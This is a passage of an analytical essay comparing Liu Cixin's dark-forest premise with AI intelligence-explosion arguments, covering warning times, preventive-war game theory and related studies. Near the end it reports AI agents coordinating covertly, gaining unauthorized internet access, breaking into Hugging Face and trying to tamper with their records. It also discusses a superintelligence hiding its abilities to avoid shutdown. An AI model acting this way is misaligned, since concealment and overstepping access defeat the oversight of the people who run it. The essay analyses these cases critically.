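These distances assume that the watcher can see the takeoff begin, which is doubtful. Even on Earth, outsiders learned of the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss nine months late. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away today's Earth could be detected with the telescopes humans have or are planning.

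| Sign of technology | Greatest distance |
|---|---|
| Radar beams aimed at planets and asteroids | 12,000 light-years |
| Transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 light-years |
| Nitrogen dioxide, mostly from burning fuel | 5.7 light-years |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 light-years |
| City lights | 0.036 light-years |
| The extra heat of a city like Hong Kong | 0.0005 light-years (about Neptune's distance) |

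At 10 light-years, only radar and spacecraft transmissions would be detectable, and only while a beam pointed at the watcher. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses about one part in 20,000 of humanity's power, and a distant observer could not tell from its radio signals or heat what the computers were working on. Better telescopes would help a little. A radio receiver a hundred times as sensitive picks up the same signal ten times as far away, so the watcher could detect phone networks at 40 light-years, but would learn from them only that people have phones.

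Signs of technology may even fade as the danger grows. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, calculates how long a civilization stays detectable with a formula of the same form as the one for warning time:

τ = ln(Kmax/Kmin) / α

Kmin is the level of technology at which the civilization first becomes detectable, Kmax is the level at which it moves on to technology that the observer cannot detect, and α is the growth rate of its technology. Garrett guesses that Kmax is a million times Kmin, but an error in this ratio has little effect because the detectable period depends on its logarithm. If technology doubles every 25 years, the civilization is detectable for about 500 years, and if it doubles every five years, for about 100. For AI-driven growth of 100% a year or more, he estimates less than 20 years. Earth has already become harder to notice in one respect.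 *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) describes how humans went from a few powerful broadcasting antennas to billions of weak, directional digital devices in less than fifty years.

Garrett recommends looking for waste heat, but the heat that astronomers have searched for would appear much too late to serve as a warning. In *Project Hephaistos I*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022) looked for swarms of collectors that absorb between 1% and 90% of a star's light. One percent of the Sun's output is about 200 billion times the power humans use. A target would reach the twelvefold level more than thirty doublings in power use before such a survey could detect it.

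An industrial explosion on a planet's surface should be visible earlier than that, for example as solar panels over much of the land. It would be harder to see if the builders polluted little. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, three of the ten imagined futures have a large technological society on a planet whose spectrum looks just like that of Earth before farming.

Even a very good telescope might not help. Suppose the watcher notices as soon as the target's energy use has doubled. If the target's energy use keeps doubling every year, it reaches twelve times its original level only 2.6 years later. A response would arrive in time only if the watcher were within 1.3 light-years, so no watcher at another star could wait to see the doubling before responding.

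### Who could make the leap, and who has already made it

AI can speed up only a target that is already close to building computers. Binder's calculation starts from an economy with steel mills and chip factories that robots can take over, and foragers have neither. On the human timetable, with the same illustrative dates, a watcher 1,000 light-years away would have to worry about a society like the Roman Empire under Claudius. It would have to be some 6,000 light-years away to worry about the people of 10,000 BCE. AI therefore adds almost no support to the literal version of Liu's premise, because it doesn't shorten the time from hunting to industry.

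Contact might shorten the last stage of a society's technological development. A watcher that transmitted a capable AI program to a society with computers would give it much of a takeoff in one message, but the same message would be useless to a society without computers.

A target able to make the leap might choose not to. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that competition makes such restraint unstable, because if one country bans the robots, another will become far richer by allowing them. This is a strong argument about Earth, but it depends on there being rival countries. A planet with a single government could hold back indefinitely, and an observer might be unable to tell whether a planet had one government or several.

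A watcher that can strike has probably also been through its own takeoff, perhaps very long ago. Hitting a planet around another star takes a lot more energy than humanity has, and automated industry is the quickest way anyone has proposed to get it. Garrett thinks it reasonable to assume that any other intelligence that exists is already well past its transition to AI. Liu's Trisolarans are an odd exception, since they can turn a proton into a computer and still expect humans to overtake them within four centuries.

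A watcher that had its takeoff a million years ago would be hard to frighten, like other old civilizations, partly because it has had time to place probes near its neighbours. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that it is hard to explain why a civilization with self-running AI and industry would not send out at least quiet probes, for instance to preserve its knowledge or observe rare living worlds. A probe in the target's system could follow the takeoff in the news. If the probe could act on its own within a year, a target that doubled its power every year would not grow fast enough to escape it. Escaping would take something like the month-long doublings near Binder's physical limit.

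Such a watcher would also rarely find a neighbour in the middle of a takeoff. If a takeoff lasts fifty years and civilizations last a million, about one in 20,000 is going through one at any time.

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) earlier suggested that AI usually ends a civilization before the civilization can spread to other planets. Garrett argues that software improves much faster than spacecraft, so the danger from AI arrives while everyone still lives on one planet. AI weapons might escalate a war faster than anyone could stop it, or a superintelligent AI might eliminate people as a nuisance. He estimates that a civilization can communicate by radio for only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic guesses about how often intelligent life arises, that leaves one or two civilizations communicating by radio in the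 galaxy at any time.

If he is right, a watcher 100 light-years away would take 200 years to respond, and would usually hit a planet whose civilization had already destroyed itself. There would also be very few watchers, and hardly any would have a neighbour that close.

The weak point is that an AI that kills its makers may outlive them. One objection, published on Centauri Dreams, is that a machine civilization should itself show up in searches as it spreads, and astronomers have found none. Garrett agrees that machines would be well suited to travel between stars, and he takes the lack of any sign of them as evidence that something stops technical civilizations within a few centuries. AI could be the cause only if it perished along with its makers, as it might in a nuclear war. After a successful takeover, the watcher would instead face machines that controlled the factories.

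## How close is the parallel?

In 2026 Liu described AI in terms that recall his technological explosion, though he has not connected the two himself. *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The gravity of reality and the boundaries of imagination"; 米, 刘 and colleagues, 2026) records a discussion he joined at the China Science Fiction Convention on 28 March. When Mi Lei, a technology investor, suggested that humans and machines would merge, Liu thought this was probably something people tell themselves for comfort. He repeated someone else's comparison of AI to a high-speed train that makes no stops, which will pass us the instant it catches up and keep pulling further ahead. By then, he said, adding a little human intelligence to it would hardly matter.

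This is close to what Luo Ji says about a weak civilization overtaking a strong one, with humans as the strong one. But Liu was talking about how far behind we would be, and he drew no conclusion about attacking anybody. When Mi asked how he would write AI into *The Three-Body Problem*, he talked instead about *The Wandering Earth*, saying its characters could now upload themselves into a small machine to escape the disaster. The danger he described that day does not require a technological leap. He described a "road of no return" on which people hand minor decisions to AI, then important ones, until they no longer want the power back and could not use it if they had it.

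By October he sounded more relaxed. In People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026), he expressed "a strong affection for AI" and said that even if AI surpassed people quickly, humanity would still have "many cards to play". He now thought humans and AI might well merge, which he had doubted in March. He also said he might hesitate to use some of his novel's darker ideas today. He had meant them as story devices, but many readers took them as cosmic sociology.

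### Step by step

Comparing the two arguments requires deciding what takes the place of the alien civilization. It could be an AI system watched by the company that built it, or a rival country's AI project watched by a government.

| | Distant civilization | AI system, watched by its developer | Rival's AI project, watched by a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the leap | Anything, inside or outside | AI doing the research that improves AI | AI doing the research that improves AI |
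| Evidence that it could happen | Human history | About a decade of measurements | The same, plus leaks and spying |
| Delay before the watcher knows | One year per light-year | Short, if the developer is looking | Months, or until somebody talks |
| Fastest response | A weapon, taking at least another year per light-year | Stopping the work | Talks, trade controls, laws, sabotage |
| Can the watcher check intentions? | No | Partly, with tests and records | Partly, with inspections and spies |
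| Head start of one side over the other | Probably hundreds of thousands of years | Does not apply | Months or a few years |

Both arguments start from past acceleration, which alone is poor evidence about what comes next, as von Foerster's doomsday curve showed. Advocates of the AI argument add a mechanism, and researchers can check whether it is working. If r, the returns to research, turned out to be 0.7 once AI did all the research, the case for a software explosion would fail. No observation would count against Luo Ji's claim in the same way, because a civilization that has stagnated for ten thousand years might still have a technological explosion.

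Liu drew on a computer simulation as well as history. *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet* (Konior, 2026) describes the simulation, which Liu wrote in the early 1990s. It represented each civilization as a point and ran 350,000 of them within 100,000 light-years, and it led him to conclude that deadly conflict between them was unavoidable. Models of an intelligence explosion are also simulations, but researchers can feed them measured growth rates, whereas no measurements of alien civilizations exist.

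One could repair Liu's argument with Kremer's loop between population and ideas. But a watcher would then have to know the target's population and whether its birth rate falls as it gets richer. On Earth, falling birth rates broke the loop.

The AI argument's advantage is also smaller in practice than in principle, because r can be measured but nobody has measured it well. Davidson and Houlden's range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6. According to Chan and colleagues, a better estimate needs data on how AI companies divide their research spending between people, computers for experiments and computers for running AI workers. Only the companies have those figures.

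Both arguments rest on one history. A selection effect makes our own takeoff poor evidence for Liu's premise. The AI argument avoids this effect, since nobody's existence depends on an intelligence explosion having already happened, but it has no completed example.

Whether takeoff is gradual or sudden matters much more on Earth than between stars. A response from a watcher 200 light-years away would arrive at least 400 years after the event that prompted it, so it hardly matters to the watcher whether the target's economy doubles in four years or overnight. On Earth, the speed of takeoff determines whether a government has time to pass a law.

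### Warning time on Earth

A watcher can safely wait and look again only if the warning time is longer than the response time. The same is true of a government, whose response time is how long it takes to learn of a development, make a decision, and have that decision take effect.

Outsiders learned about the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss nine months late. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force forty months later, in August 2024. A government with both delays would take about four years to respond, as long as a watcher two light-years away whose weapons travel at nearly the speed of light. That would be much too slow if fully automated research became ten times as fast in a year and a half, as Chan and colleagues calculate.

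They propose preparing the response in advance and activating it when evidence appears. This is like building a weapon without firing it, which, as an earlier section showed, helps a watcher most when its target is near. Because the decision is made beforehand, only the delays in getting the evidence and acting on it remain.

How often observers check also matters, because a yearly review of AI could miss most of a takeoff. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want governments to set concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

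Anthropic's figures show how soon such a trigger might go off. The share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026, and if the odds kept rising at that rate, it would have passed half in October. A review held every August would have found the figure below the trigger, then missed the crossing for ten months. (Leading work under human supervision is not quite the same as automating it, so this is only a rough guide.)

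The developer itself can respond much faster. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test of its hacking ability. An interstellar watcher cannot switch off the part of its target that worries it, or design the target differently next time.

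The party that can respond fastest also has the most to lose by responding. An AI company that pauses may lose ground to its competitors, whereas Liu's watcher gives up nothing when its target stops growing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI decided to slow down days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies have signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

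Governments watching each other's projects are more like Liu's civilizations, except that secrecy, rather than distance, limits what they can see. Companies use their best systems internally first, so much automation could happen before outsiders saw any of it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether a takeoff in the United States would be slow enough for China to notice. Spies can follow what a rival is building, but predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder. Many influential people in China also doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, a takeoff could surprise China even if its spies had reported on the work that led to it.

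People can reduce the secrecy around AI development, whereas no agreement between civilizations could shorten the light lag. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard figures to governments and auditors, such as how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving, along with any incidents involving internal systems.

AI might also shorten response times. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI. Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Response time on Earth therefore depends on the threat, whereas between stars it has a minimum that no technology can reduce, unless the watcher placed a probe near the other civilization in advance.

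### Objections to one and to the other

Thorstad's doubts about returns to research are a serious problem for the AI argument but hardly matter for Liu's. A watcher 100 light-years away has to worry even about a target that grows 3.5% a year, if that growth continues for two centuries without a long interruption. This doesn't require self-improvement, and diminishing returns would remove the threat only if they nearly stopped growth.

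The need to test ideas in the physical world applies to both a technological explosion and an AI takeoff. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulates an ordinary agent and a superintelligent one that search for the right hypothesis by testing candidates. When three-quarters of the search space is noise, the superintelligent agent is 7.5 times as fast, mostly because the ordinary agent wastes time on bad ideas. The superintelligent agent still needs 13 steps, compared with 12 on an easier problem. Greater intelligence eliminates unnecessary tests but does not speed up the necessary ones.

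This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could transform the physical world in days, though the paper accepts that software is an exception because tests there are quick. The objection is weak against Liu's premise. Applying the same factor of 7.5 to Luo Ji's three hundred years of modern technology stretches a toy model a long way, but even then the explosion takes only forty years. That is too fast for any watcher more than twenty light-years away to see and respond to before it ends.

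Liu's plot depends on the same bottleneck, because the Trisolarans stop human progress by spoiling experiments. He seems to see a similar limit on AI. 凤凰网's *刘慈欣谈AI* (2026), a venture-capital firm's column on a Chinese news site, presents him as worried about AI that designs its own successor. It offers the consolation that people control the supply of computing power, and their inability to provide enough of it may protect them.

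In both arguments, a ceiling on technology removes the danger only if it lies below the lethal threshold. Population figures for dates like 10,000 BCE are guesses, but this weakens only the arguments that extrapolate from long-run history. Measurements of AI progress don't have this problem, though they cover only a short period.

The strongest objection to Liu's premise is that neighbouring civilizations of similar age are probably very rare. This objection does not apply to AI developers. Rival developers started within a few years of each other, and the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI score almost the same on Epoch AI's index. The premise requires near-equals who could each suddenly pull ahead, and these are far easier to find in the AI industry than in the galaxy.

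Unlike Liu's civilizations, rivals on Earth can also talk within seconds, deal with each other repeatedly, and sometimes inspect each other's facilities. These are among the conditions under which Changkun's model allows peace. The rivals also know who most of the other players are, because training the largest models takes huge data centres. Dam shows that when there is an even chance that some unseen party will act, an argument that ignores unseen parties cannot securely justify striking another civilization or taking any other course. Secret AI projects could raise the same problem on Earth, but probably on a smaller scale.

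Both arguments can rest heavily on a small chance of ruin, but the AI argument depends on this less. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that fully automated research would accelerate at about 60%, although whether an acceleration would end in disaster is a separate question. When the chance is small, the case for acting on it depends on the resources and harm involved. Sarma and colleagues compare planning for advanced AI with planning for a war over Taiwan, which defence officials do without agreeing on how likely the war is. Such planning takes few resources and harms nobody if the war never comes.

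This is the main reason the AI argument usually ends in a call for preparation or delay. Chan and colleagues ask for more visibility, ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and help for society to adapt. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* separates problems that people could leave for a well-behaved superintelligence to solve from those they must deal with earlier, because some opportunities close before it arrives. In some cases, though, the fear of falling behind might lead a state to threaten or attack a rival's AI project.

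### A machine that keeps quiet

Bogna Konior, a media theorist at NYU Shanghai, compares the two cases at another point, where the target hides. One chapter of her book presents a dark forest theory of intelligence. Tests of machine intelligence since Alan Turing's have assumed that a clever machine will reveal itself in conversation. Konior thinks a truly intelligent one might stay silent or play dumb, because it would find itself among people who discuss switching it off. In Konior and Cecchetto, in *Conversations on lifestyle*, she suggests that superintelligence could already exist without our knowing, just as the silence of the sky does not prove that nobody is there. (She also points out that Liu's trilogy is not about the internet.)

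If she is right, the warning time becomes very short, because the danger first shows itself when the AI is already close to the lethal threshold. Her point about silence is correct as far as it goes, but silence is no evidence for a hidden AI either. The odds that one exists change by this ratio:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence | hidden AI) / P(silence | no AI)

Silence is certain whether an AI is perfectly hidden or doesn't exist, so the likelihood ratio is one and the silence is not evidence either way. David Cecchetto, who interviewed her, compared the situation to a witch hunt, in which no behaviour can clear the accused.

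Perfect concealment is a better assumption for aliens than for AI, because an astronomer sees only what leaves the planet, while a developer has the system's computers, training records and electricity bills, and can run a copy of it a thousand times under different conditions. AI systems would also presumably be bad at hiding before they became good at it. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on hacking tests, coordinated through an improvised message board. They gained unauthorized internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, but people found out. The incident shows that AI systems may try to conceal their actions and that such attempts can fail, though we hear only about the failures.

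Konior also has to answer the charge of anthropomorphism, since we know fear and secrecy from our own experience. A conversation with her in The Philosophical Salon presents the objection as weaker for AI than for extraterrestrials, because AI learns from human writing. That seems right, since language models are trained on many stories about machines that hide from their makers, while we don't know what an alien would have learned from.

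### Naudé's alien AI

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) combines the two arguments. He starts with the path that many people expect AI to take on Earth, in which a self-improving system quickly becomes superintelligent, becomes the world's only decision-maker within about forty years, and eventually spreads through the galaxy. He expects the same elsewhere because of the Copernican principle, under which we should not assume that Earth is special. Some civilizations may have a head start of hundreds of millions of years, so any advanced one we meet will probably be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human abilities or better. He argues that it would threaten us for the reasons Liu gives and because civilizations compete for territory. He concludes that humanity should speed up AI development, keep its economy growing and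 try to solve the Fermi paradox, while not drawing attention to itself.

The Copernican step is shaky because it starts from a forecast. Earth has not yet produced a galactic AI, and if the forecast is wrong here, it is probably wrong elsewhere for the same reasons. A better argument for the same conclusion relies on machines lasting a long time. Suppose that only one civilization in a hundred is succeeded by AI, and that the AI successors last a thousand times as long as other civilizations. At any given time, about 91% of existing civilizations would then be artificial. Garrett's suggestion that AI destroys civilizations within a couple of centuries would undermine this argument if the machines died too.

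The next step, from AGI to danger, adds little to the parallel. Naudé lists the technological explosion as one of the two premises of the dark forest, but the games he uses do not include growth. In the first, humanity broadcasts a signal and the aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. Replying and staying silent are both worth zero to them, and only striking has a positive value, because it removes a possible future threat. A strike always succeeds, uses no resources and attracts no one else's attention. With those payoffs the aliens strike whether or not humanity's technology is growing. The premise also fits badly with his picture of an AI hundreds of millions of years ahead of us, which would have little reason to fear that we will overtake it. Naudé warns that such minds might prefer to cooperate or to avoid each other.

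His advice to hurry fails because the threat is too remote. He cites Hanson's estimate that we should meet an expanding civilization in around 500 million years. If we treat that as a one in 500 million chance each year, delaying AGI by ten years adds about one in 50 million to the chance of meeting such a civilization before we have AGI. If the delay made an AI catastrophe on Earth even one percentage point less likely, that reduction in risk would be 500,000 times as large as the increase.

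In a footnote, Naudé argues that without AGI humanity may eventually fall to an alien AI, and that with it we have at least a small chance of surviving. This is a reason to build AGI at some point in the next few million years, but not specifically in the next ten. The estimate of 500 million years is for civilizations that expand, and a silent hunter could be much nearer. But for a ten-year delay to be as dangerous as that one percentage point, the chance of an attack would have to be about one in a thousand every year. An AI built ten years sooner would also have to stop an attacker with a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

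## Does a possible leap justify striking first?

Luo Ji's hunter shoots the infant because of what it may become. That makes the attack preventive rather than pre-emptive, since a pre-emptive strike is meant to stop an attack believed to be on its way. Governments have often considered preventive war against rivals that were growing stronger, and political scientists have worked out when it could make sense.

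### When power is shifting

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it by force, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would do better with an equal split. States that understand this should always find a bargain, yet they fight. One of Fearon's explanations is that the bargain may not last. If one state is growing stronger, it will be able to demand more later, and no court can enforce the promises it makes today.

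Powell (2006) calculated how large the shift in power has to be. Let p be the rising state's present chance of winning, Δ the amount by which that chance will grow, and d the share of the prize that a war destroys. The declining state can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) from fighting now. If it waits, the rising state will be able to win (p + Δ)(1 − d) by force and will not settle for less, which leaves the declining state at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). A state that cares about the long run therefore does better by fighting now if

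Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the rising state's chance of winning has to grow by more than 25 percentage points before the declining state would attack. If war would destroy half of it, no shift is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 1. This calculation assumes that the declining state gets the best terms the rising state could be relied on to keep. Fearon instead assumed that the rising state takes all it can get, in which case a patient declining state would attack over a much smaller shift.

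Krainin (2015) found that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. If a rival's chances of winning a war rise by two percentage points a year, no single year's gain is an emergency, but the rival gains 30 points in fifteen years. Similarly, a watcher 150 light-years away has reason to worry about a target that grows at an ordinary 2.4% a year.

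Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders were willing to risk a wide war partly because they saw Russian military power growing. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria act against Serbia.

In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. A watcher 100 light-years from its target has only destruction to fear, because nobody can press for territory or trade terms when each answer takes 200 years. In both cases, the side that may grow stronger cannot bind itself now not to use its future power. But Fearon's rising state is sure to use its new strength because it gains by doing so. It is less clear what a target would gain by destroying a watcher that had left it alone for centuries.

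### The early Cold War

The United States faced this kind of decision after 1945. It was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. *NSC 68*, a policy paper written for President Truman in 1950, predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to make a devastating surprise atomic attack within four or five years. It said the United States probably already had enough force to strike a powerful blow and "open the road to victory in a long war". The paper discussed war as an option but recommended a rapid build-up of strength instead.

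The idea was still under discussion in 1954, when, as Korhonen recounts, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a proposal to bring about a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland. Supporters of such plans argued that if war has some chance of happening every year, it will happen eventually, and that a later war will be worse than an early one.

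This holds only if the yearly chance of war does not keep falling. A constant 1% a year gives a 63% chance of war over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. If the chance starts at 1% and shrinks by 3% of itself each year, the probability of war ever happening is only about 28%. The yearly chance would fall if relations between the two countries improved, or if both built weapons that could survive a first strike.

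The United States never struck first. Korhonen cites moral and political objections, but also notes that American forces could not have reliably succeeded in the late 1940s and that after 1949 the Soviet Union would almost certainly have hit back. Losing even one city seemed unacceptable. Soviet power grew as American planners had feared, but the attack they expected to follow never came. This is only one case, and it includes crises that might have ended differently.

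### How much fear is enough?

Changkun's model makes the watcher's decision into a calculation. Two civilizations have located each other, and each can strike or wait. Let q be the chance that a strike destroys its target, r the chance that the other side strikes, M the loss from extinction and K the price of launching a strike. A civilization that waits dies with probability r·q. A civilization that strikes fails with probability 1 − q, and the survivors then strike back and succeed with probability q, so it dies with probability (1 − q)·q. Striking is the better choice when

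r > 1 − q + K/(qM)

The last term becomes negligible if extinction is bad enough, but the other terms still matter because both choices risk extinction. Even a civilization that cares only about survival should hold its fire if the other side is unlikely to attack and a first strike might fail. This answers the common argument that any chance of a leap, however small, justifies a strike when the stakes are enormous.

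As before, p is the chance that the target is already hostile, and γ is the chance that a harmless target makes a lethal leap before the watcher can check on it. The total threat is π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ), which Changkun treats as the chance that the other side will strike whatever the watcher does. If π is above 1 − q, nobody can safely wait, and mutual striking is the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone). If π is below 1 − q, mutual restraint and mutual striking are both equilibria.

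Suppose p = 5% and q = 80%, so the limit on π is 20%. Restraint is possible when γ is 10%, because π is then 14.5%, but not when γ is 20%, which raises π to 24%. π reaches the limit when γ is about 16%.

Restraint may be the riskier choice even when it is possible. If a civilization thinks the other side is equally likely to strike or hold back, striking is better whenever q is above (1 − π)/2. Changkun proves that when each side observes q with a small error, both make the choice this test favours. In the first example, with γ at 10%, the threshold is 43% and q is 80%, so both would strike, though both would prefer peace. The table keeps p at 5% and shows how likely a leap must be for each result.

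| Chance that a strike succeeds (q) | Striking is the safer bet if γ is above | Striking is the only equilibrium if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 79% |
| 40% | 16% | 58% |
| 60% | 0 | 37% |
| 80% | 0 | 16% |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

In the earlier example, the target had a thousandfold gap to close and a growth trend of 2% a year. There γ, the chance of a lethal rise before a response could arrive, was 7% at 100 light-years and 32% at 150. With q at 80%, restraint would stop being possible at about 120 light-years.

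The chain of suspicion adds less to the case for striking first than Liu supposed. In the first version of Changkun's argument, each round of "they may fear that we fear them" raised the threat until it reached certainty. A September 2026 revision withdrew that claim, which holds only if some peaceful civilizations would strike at almost no provocation. If all of them need the threat to exceed 1 − q before they strike, the chain stops at once whenever π is below 1 − q.

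### Able and willing

The formula for π counts every leap as an attack, and Changkun acknowledges that this assumes power brings the will to use it. The result changes a great deal without that assumption.

If a newly powerful civilization wants to attack with probability w, then wγ replaces γ. In the example with γ = 20%, striking is the only equilibrium if w is above 79%. If newly powerful civilizations were hostile as often as any others, w would be 5%, and π would stay below 10% even if every target made the leap. Restraint would then always be possible at q = 80%. So the result depends much more on how often newly powerful civilizations want to attack than on how fast technology grows.

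A peaceful civilization that gains the power to strike is in the same position as the watcher and will hold back as long as the watcher does. Assuming that it will strike out of fear, like everybody else, is circular, because the model is supposed to explain why civilizations strike out of fear.

A better reason to worry is that power can change what a society wants, as it did for European states that first traded with distant countries and later conquered them. Another is Korhonen's point that a visitor may not need to be hostile to be dangerous, because any spacecraft fast enough to reach another star in reasonable time could wreck a planet if somebody aimed it badly or lost control of it. These dangers are real, but nobody has shown that they bring w anywhere near 79%.

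A target's future danger can also change which game the two sides are playing. In Changkun's game, nobody gains by removing a neighbour that will never attack. Fearon describes a harsher case, in which two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Each has a motive to shoot even if the other is peaceful, and without a sheriff to enforce promises, neither can rely on one. Repeated dealings do not help, because whoever trusts wrongly dies and cannot retaliate in the next round. If every neighbour may one day become deadly, removing even a peaceful one has some value, and Changkun's cautious civilizations face the same problem as the gunslingers.

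### When the target is weak

The rule r > 1 − q assumes equals. For a weak target, let a be the chance that its own strike would kill the watcher after it has leapt, and b the chance that its survivors' return strike would. Striking is then better when

r·a > (1 − q)·b

Suppose the chance that the target will ever attack is only 1%, a is 80%, and the watcher's strike works 99% of the time. If the survivors of a failed strike are nearly helpless, with b at 10%, the left side is 0.8% and the right side is 0.1%, so the watcher should strike. If they can rebuild and hit back as hard as the target would have, b is 80% and both sides are 0.8%. The case for striking an infant civilization therefore depends on how dangerous the survivors of a failed strike would be.

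Changkun tested this in a simulation. Small civilizations appear at random places and times, grow, and occasionally jump fivefold in capability. Each learns how dangerous the universe is from the strikes it sees, and strikes are more likely to succeed against weaker targets. Peaceful civilizations struck the following shares of the civilizations they found (medians of twelve runs per setting).

| Setting | Finds struck |
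|---|---|
| Standard | 36% |
| No sudden leaps | 18% |
| No hostile civilizations at all | 37% |
| Civilizations never learn from strikes they see | 14% |
| Each strike has a 60% chance of exposing the attacker to others | 14% |
| Strikes a hundred times as expensive | 1% |

Peaceful civilizations struck 68% of the civilizations they found that were at most a fifth of their size, but 1% of their peers. Only 13% of newcomers survived their first hundred steps. When every civilization had the same fixed capability, none struck first and 87% of newcomers survived.

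Leaps doubled the violence in the simulation, but perhaps not for Luo Ji's reason. The simulated civilizations judge danger by how often they see strikes destroy others, not by how likely a target is to leap. Violence probably doubled because leaps made some civilizations much larger than their neighbours, so they could attack easily.

The last row matters most. In the standard setting, the loss from making a strike is one two-thousandth of the loss from extinction, so a civilization would strike to avoid a one in two thousand chance of extinction. When the ratio is one-twentieth, striking almost stops. The energy in a thousand-tonne projectile is tiny for a civilization with the power of a whole star, so the fuel alone would not deter it. The danger that a strike creates for the attacker might.

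In a second version of the simulation, where civilizations inherit their habits instead of reasoning, striking by contrast fell to 2% or less, although it passed the model's test for the safer bet. Most victims had never noticed their attackers, so striking them removed few threats and revealed the attackers. Hiding spread in both versions, and Changkun considers it the better-supported half of Liu's theory.

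### Korhonen's dilemma

Korhonen argues that an unprovoked preventive strike is unlikely to benefit the attacker. Destroying a target that can never harm the attacker adds nothing to the attacker's security, and a target that can become a threat may also be able to retaliate.

Liu's infant civilization is harmless now but may become dangerous later. Korhonen answers that a strike would take centuries to land, and the infant may have grown up by then. A technological leap in that time would make the strike less likely to work, though the possibility of such a leap is the reason for striking.

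Suppose a strike works 95% of the time against a target that has not leapt and 30% of the time against one that has. If half of all targets leap before the strike arrives, it succeeds 62.5% of the time overall, so the threat must exceed 37.5% to justify striking. If everyone who becomes able to attack also wants to, the threat is 52.5% and the watcher should still strike. If only one in twenty wants to, the threat is about 7% and the watcher should wait. Korhonen's reply is therefore incomplete by itself, but it is strong without the assumption that ability brings willingness.

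He also estimates an attacker's chance of getting away with it. The attacker has to identify every important target, hit them all hard enough, leave nobody able to retaliate, and avoid a reaction from any unseen neighbour. If it is 95% sure of each condition, and the four are independent, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. At 90% it is 34%. To get below 1%, the attacker would have to be 99.75% sure of each.

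For comparison, Korhonen cites nuclear strategists who think that the power to destroy ten cities is enough to deter the United States or Russia. Even the ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the population. He thinks that a nearly one-in-five chance of losing a planet should make anybody cautious. But punishment that severe is not certain, and a civilization that feared extinction enough might accept worse odds.

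Survivors are the hardest problem for an attacker. Korhonen argues that a few thousand people could refill a planet quickly by cosmic standards. His example starts with five thousand people, who would take about 1,400 years to reach seven billion at 1% growth a year. His figure of a little over 700 years requires 2% growth. Survivors in a distant space habitat might keep their technology and need far less time. They would also know that someone out there attacks without warning. An attacker could leave machines behind to hunt them, but that would take more resources and more could go wrong.

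The target may also be bait. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilization could imitate a primitive one to find out who attacks primitive civilizations, and then destroy the attacker. An attacker could learn to tell real primitive civilizations from imitations only by experience, and any mistake might get it destroyed.

He admits that aliens might see extermination as a sacred duty or be too advanced for any retaliation to harm them, and his argument does not cover either case. He also offers evidence against his position: a slow fusion-powered probe travelling at 12% of the speed of light might be visible only 12 to 24 hours before impact. An attacker could easily hit a planet but would find it hard to be sure that nobody was left.

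### Witnesses

An attacker also has to consider civilizations it has not found, because if civilizations are common enough to worry about, many could witness a strike. If Korhonen's million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, about 370 would lie within 1,000 light-years of any point. If a strike had a one-in-a-thousand chance of provoking each of them, it would have a 31% chance of provoking at least one.

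Unseen parties do not always favour restraint, however. Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision and found that ten take the list of players as known. His own model lets unseen agents attack the watcher, attack the target or help the watcher, possibly in response to what the watcher does. He asks how likely such interference can be before it overturns a choice that looks best without it. If m is that choice's advantage in expected survival, counted in steps of time, the choice is safe only while the probability of interference is at most

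m / (m + a(n − 1))

where a is the chance of getting through a step that brings no attack and n is the number of steps to come.

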